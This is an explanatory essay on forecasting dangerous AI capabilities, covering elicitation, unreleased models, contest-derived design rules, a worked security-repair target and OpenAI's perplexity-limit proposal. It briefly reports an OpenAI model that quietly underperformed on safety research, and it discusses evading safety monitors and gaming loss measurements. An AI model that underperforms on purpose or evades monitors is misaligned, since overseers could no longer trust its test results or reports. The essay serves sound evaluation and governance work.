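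*Elicitation* is the effort that testers put into getting a system's best performance, through tools, prompts, computing power or extra training. Contest entrants generally make this effort because they want to win. DeepMind, for example, had a strong incentive to show AlphaGo at its best against Lee Sedol. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities has less incentive to seek the highest score, because a low one may leave it free to release the model sooner.

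Even small differences in set-up affect a model's scores when its capability hasn't changed. In January, METR moved its tests to Inspect, software developed by the UK government's AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with METR's old software and 78 with Inspect, and its scores across the tasks were significantly better with the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 minutes to 164 with Inspect, though that difference could be chance.

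Weak elicitation spoils the most useful result a safety test can give. In the earlier example, a failure brought the chance of a dangerous capability down from 20% to zero. Suppose that poor prompting makes 30% of the capable models fail too, and that the results of the other models stay the same:

**chance after a failure = (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 16%**

A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test now reassures almost no one. Ten days of access may be enough for outside testers to show that a model has a capability, but not finding one in that time is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

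### Models that outsiders cannot see

A contest's progress curve covers everyone who enters, while public AI tests cover only the models that developers choose to make available. METR's November update, for example, used public models. OpenAI was assessing Astra in August, before customers could use it, so its staff had evidence that outsiders could not have included in a progress curve.

Outside evaluators with special access can narrow this gap but not close it. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for them. METR adds that much of the redacted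 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasters who work from published scores start from an out-of-date figure. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 3.6-month delay makes it appear half as long as it is. Forecasters also cannot tell whether the delay is constant. If developers begin to hold models back for longer, perhaps for safety reasons, the public curve will flatten while the strongest models continue to improve.

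### Scores that fall by choice

AI developers sometimes lower a capability on purpose because they think it is dangerous, which the makers of Go programs did not do. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed twice as many tasks. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

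A plot of only the released models would show a rise from 33% to 81% and understate what Moonshot's methods could produce. The lower score is still the right one for judging the model as released, at least at first. But Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in November, so other people can train it further and might recover some of the lost ability. Which score to forecast therefore depends on whether the concern is what a product does today or what people could make from it.

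A model can also lower its own results. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. If a model did the same in a test of dangerous capabilities, testers would mistake unwillingness for inability, and giving the model more time or better tools might not correct the error. Testers could check for this by comparing the model's results on the test with its results on harmless tasks that need the same skills.

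## Designing a forecasting target for a dangerous capability

Grand challenges are meant to speed up progress towards a goal, whereas a warning target should measure progress towards a dangerous capability without speeding it up. The contests still offer lessons about measurement, but the features that attracted people, money and training material are drawbacks in a warning target.

### Whether a published target speeds dangerous work

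DARPA's first desert race had 106 applicants and its second had 195. A public target such as "an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network without help" could also attract people to work on the capability, and the test itself could help them build it. ImageNet's organisers attributed the 2012 breakthrough partly to the large supply of training photographs. Developers can likewise train a model on automatically scored security tasks by rewarding each success.

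It is uncertain how much contests sped up these fields, because nobody knows how fast the fields would have moved without them. Prizes do not always attract capable people, and the Loebner Prize drew almost only amateurs. One more test probably adds little when companies already earn money from a skill, as they do from programming. A target for making a pathogen is more worrying, because few companies have a commercial reason to get better at it and a public score might give them one.

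Testers can reduce the risk by keeping the test problems secret. CASP's organisers publish the problems and withhold the answers, but for a dangerous capability the problems may need protection too. Outsiders then can't check them for mistakes. Researchers could find the mistakes in ImageNet's validation labels only because those labels were public. Testers could let a few auditors see the current problems and publish old ones once they are harmless.

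Using a defensive version of the task also helps, because nobody then has to build a working attack. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge awarded points for repairing flaws, and a forecasting target could score repairs alone. Finding flaws is a large part of both attack and defence, so a defensive score gives some evidence of the ability to attack. That evidence is incomplete, because an attacker must also get into a network and stay unnoticed, and no repair task tests those skills.

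Someone still has to hold the secret tasks and run the models. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on the release of that Anthropic model, argues that testers with shallow access may miss dangerous abilities that users later bring out with more time and newer techniques. It contrasts such access with that given by Google DeepMind, which let outside groups turn down or switch off a model's safety filters. But testers who depend on a company for access may have to accept its redactions, as METR did with Anthropic. A contract could list a few facts that the company may not redact, such as the level a model reached and the date.

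### Seven rules from the contests

A warning target needs a ladder of levels, with the harder ones ready before the easier ones saturate. The Ing Prize's ladder of handicaps recorded four steps of progress in six years, whereas DARPA's first race had a single finish line, so its official result was that nobody won. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how quickly a single test can go from too hard to too easy to be useful. On the exam questions of MMLU, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and no model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The Ing record is also the best argument against ladders, since extrapolating from it gave a date nine years too early. Levels measured in hours of specialist work would at least not depend on which children played, as the Ing levels did, although Fithian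 found that equal steps in human time are not equally hard for AI.

Using new blind problems in each round, as CASP does, stops developers from training on the answers. It also makes rounds hard to compare, because a lower score may just mean the problems were harder. Testers can check this by running old systems on the new tasks. If last year's best agent completed 60% of the old set but only 50% of the new one, the new set is harder. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests moving to problems that nobody has solved, such as the open problems attached to FrontierMath. Their answers cannot leak, but there is no human time or score to compare with, so they belong at the hardest end of a series of tasks ordered by difficulty.

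Precautions should take effect when a specified event happens instead of on a set date, because a date passes whether or not the danger has arrived. RoboCup's Humanoid League drafted rules of this kind, which wait for three teams to qualify and then give 20 months' notice. For a dangerous capability, a single system should trigger the rule, because one is enough to do harm, and the precautions have to be ready when it appears instead of 20 months later. Forecasters object that a rule without a date can never be late, so the date should go into a separate published forecast.

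AlphaGo's rating rose from amateur to professional strength when DeepMind gave it more hardware, so a score means little without *a stated budget for computing power and elicitation*. A government or a criminal group could spend more than the testers did, so testers can run each agent at several budgets, say $100, $1,000 and $10,000 a task. If the agent's success rate rises from 20% to 35% to 50%, a larger budget would probably raise it further. If the rate stays near 50% at all three budgets, money is not the main limit.

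The year in which ImageNet's winners overtook people depended on which human baseline was used. With several baselines, testers can choose the one that fits the threat. Beginners are the right comparison if the fear is that AI will let untrained people do harm, and leading specialists are right if the fear is that AI will give a capable group abilities it lacks. Specialists are scarce and expensive, so testers might time beginners and ordinary professionals on short tasks and save specialists for tasks slightly too hard for the best current system.

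In CASP, the precision of predicted contacts rose two years before the 2018 advance in structure prediction, but it stayed flat in 2020, when the largest advance occurred. Leading indicators are still worth recording, but forecasters should treat a rise as a reason to prepare without taking a flat trend as reassurance. For security agents, the indicator might be the share of steps an agent completes before its first serious error.

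The last rule, *a separate measure of real-world effect*, is based on the 13-year gap between the Urban Challenge and Waymo's public taxi service. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a trial in which beginners simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Such trials are too slow to give early warning, since developers may have replaced the model before the results appear, but they can help interpret the faster tests. If agents climb two levels and the trials show no change in what people can do, the levels overstate the danger.

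### A worked target for software security

Suppose an independent testing body, which tests only repairs, wants to know when AI agents will be able to do a month of a security specialist's work without help. The figures in this example are invented, except for the doubling time.

| Level | Length of task for a specialist | What developers do when an agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 hours | Submit every new model for testing |
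| 2 | 10 hours | Start building the safeguard |
| 3 | 40 hours | Let outsiders try to defeat the safeguard |
| 4 | 160 hours | Release no model without the safeguard |

The safeguard might be a system that checks who is asking for advanced security work and watches what the agent does with the access it gets. The resolution criteria for each level are:

1. The testing body prepares two sets of 20 tasks. Each task is a flaw in real software that nobody has made public.
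2. The agent receives the source code and a report of a crash. It has seven days and $10,000 of computing, and no human help.
3. At least two specialists attempt each task. The average time of those who succeed must be within 25% of the level's length.
4. Two reviewers, who do not know who wrote a repair, must agree that it removes the cause and leaves the program working.
5. An agent reaches the level if it repairs at least ten of the 20 flaws in both sets. Unreleased models count, and the date is the day the test ends.

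The fourth rule is there because many repairs of the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws passed the automatic tests but not a review by people.

The second set of tasks makes it less likely that an agent passes by luck. An agent that can repair only 35% of such flaws has a 12% chance of repairing ten or more in a set of 20. If developers submit ten agents like that, the chance that at least one passes is 73%. Requiring a pass on both sets cuts that chance to 14%. But an agent with a true rate of 50% would pass both sets only 35% of the time, so this requirement also delays the warning. The testing body could treat one pass as a reason to prepare and use two passes to settle the forecast.

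Timing human specialists on the tasks is the main expense. Forty tasks at Level 2 need 800 hours of specialist work, while forty at Level 4 need 12,800, or more than six years for one person working full time. The testing body would therefore have to start work on Level 4 long before any agent was close to that level.

On 1 January 2027, the best agent completes five-hour tasks half the time. A forecaster gives the following chances that an agent will reach Level 4.

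| Period ending | Chance in this period | Chance by the end of it | Squared error if an agent reaches Level 4 in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 5% | 5% | 0.0025 |
| December 2027 | 20% | 25% | 0.5625 |
| June 2028 | 30% | 55% | 0.2025 |
| December 2028 | 20% | 75% | 0.0625 |
| June 2029 | 10% | 85% | 0.0225 |
| Later or never | 15% | | |

Each of the first five rows is a yes-or-no question, "Will an agent reach Level 4 by this date?", with its own Brier score. The five scores average 0.17. The average would be 0.07 if an agent reached Level 4 in April 2028, and 0.33 if none had reached it by the end of June 2029. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

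This average penalises forecasting too late a date as much as forecasting too early a date, but a developer who has to build a safeguard would not consider the two errors equally bad.

**The lead time.** The calculation needs the current level, the threshold and the doubling time, for which METR's 3.6 months will serve:

**lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)**

The threshold is 160 hours, 32 times the current level of five hours, so reaching it takes five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the lead time is 18 months. Suppose the safeguard takes 12 months to build.

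| Case | Lead time | When the safeguard is ready, if work starts now |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend continues | 18 months | 6 months early |
| Doubling time halves to 1.8 months | 9 months | 3 months late |
| Task length jumps by two doublings, to 20 hours | 10.8 months | 1.2 months late |
| Both | 5.4 months | 6.6 months late |

A halved doubling time is plausible. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. A 90% rise in the growth rate would cut a doubling time by 47%.

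A jump of two doublings equals 7.2 months of progress at the old rate, so it shortens the lead time by that much. AlphaFold2 was a year ahead of its trend by the most conservative estimate. A one-year jump here would leave only six months of lead time, but it would require a tenfold rise in task length, so it may be less likely in a field that already moves this fast.

Working backwards gives the level at which a developer should start building:

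**starting level = threshold ÷ 2^(building time ÷ doubling time)**

On the current trend, a developer can start building the safeguard as late as when the best agent reaches 16 hours and still finish in time, so starting at Level 2 (10 hours) looks safe. If the doubling time halves, the latest starting point falls to 1.6 hours, which the best agent has already passed. A developer who wants protection against that case would need to start before Level 2. The forecast also supports starting early, because it gives a 25% chance that an agent will reach Level 4 by the end of 2027, when a safeguard begun in January would be ready. Starting early costs money and may inconvenience customers before the safeguard is needed, so a developer has to decide whether a one-in-four chance of being late is worse.

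Testing delays shorten the lead time further. If the testing body runs a round every three months and needs a month to judge the repairs, an agent may reach a level four months before anybody announces it, which is longer than one doubling period.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a target of a very different kind. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. They measure its success by the model's *loss* on text it has not seen:

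**loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)**

**perplexity = e^loss**

Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict, so progress in prediction is what to track. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a milestone. Each limit is therefore an event-triggered threshold that is lifted when developers reach the milestone.

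Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argued more broadly that AI should keep improving, but with limits on how capable it becomes relative to people, and with proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

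Perplexity has advantages as a measurement. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, which gives them some lead time, and they do not have to elicit a model's best performance. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up while many benchmarks became obsolete. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that it is an excellent research tool, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) he objects to using it as a limit.

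OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss more than five years at the old rate, and an extrapolation made in January 2026 would have missed this acceleration.

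The slow years would have misled a forecaster too. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours in that period. Loss nearly stalled while the models improved rapidly, much as CASP's contact precision nearly stalled in 2020.

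The post also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may result from how OpenAI measured it. One version of this criticism is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the choice between code, web pages and other text hardly changed the results for 19 models whose weights are public, though OpenAI's models could differ.

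Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan uses. The scores are from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
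| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress at the rate Epoch AI found for the leading models, but the loss did not reflect it. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound because it has to rule out dangerous models.

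Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make the loss look worse, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable the model is.

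Auditors would notice that, but a developer could use a subtler method, such as training a model to move 10% of its probability from real tokens to symbols that never occur in the text. The loss would rise by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. If OpenAI's figures use the same units, this increase would cancel almost five years of progress at the old rate. The developer could then recover the original model by ignoring those symbols.

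The third objection is that if developers limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Pachocki had anticipated part of this. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki's original post concedes, including advances outside pretraining and the lack of a link to tests that would tell developers what to do. Pachocki proposed perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures refute a limit on loss alone but not the whole proposal.

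**Comparing companies.** Models split text into tokens differently, and the number of tokens affects perplexity. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* gives a correction:

**adjusted perplexity of B = (perplexity of B)^(tokens used by B ÷ tokens used by A)**

Suppose model A splits a text into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while model B splits it into 800 and has a perplexity of 5. B is the better predictor, because its perplexity adjusted to A's token count is 5^0.8, or about 3.6. This adjustment works only if both models predict the same text. Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own text, so nobody can tell from their published curves which company is ahead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared text.

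Even then, a lower perplexity does not guarantee a better model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models.

**How much a limit would slow progress.** Ivanov estimated how quickly the 19 public models improved when perplexity stayed the same. Their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points for the best public models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the security agents in the worked example slowed in the same proportion, their doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 6.9 months and the lead time from 18 months to about 35. At the upper end of the interval, the lead time would be 24 months. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies, which would have a strong incentive to improve the later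 stages faster once they could no longer improve pretraining.

Some of the extra time might not last. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would go on discovering better methods that the limit kept them from using. If a company later broke the agreement, or somebody stole the methods, capabilities could quickly return almost to the old trend. The longer a limit has been in force, the larger the jump a forecaster should expect if that happens. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time, and would favour it more if it also restricted the search for better pretraining methods.

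*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could once follow progress from outside, because larger training runs needed more chips and energy. That has become harder. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. To check progress, auditors would have to work inside the companies, which Kaplan also wants.

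Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they have the weaknesses of other tests. Capability scores can saturate, depend on how well testers elicit the capability, and are available only after most of the training is over. The two proposals would work better together, using a fall in loss as the leading indicator and the finished model's results as the threshold.

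Either version needs resolution criteria before anybody can forecast it. Pachocki's condition for lifting a limit is that monitoring reaches "a certain concrete milestone". A usable milestone might require monitors to catch 95% of the sabotage that outside testers hid in 200 tasks, with at most one false alarm in 100 harmless tasks.
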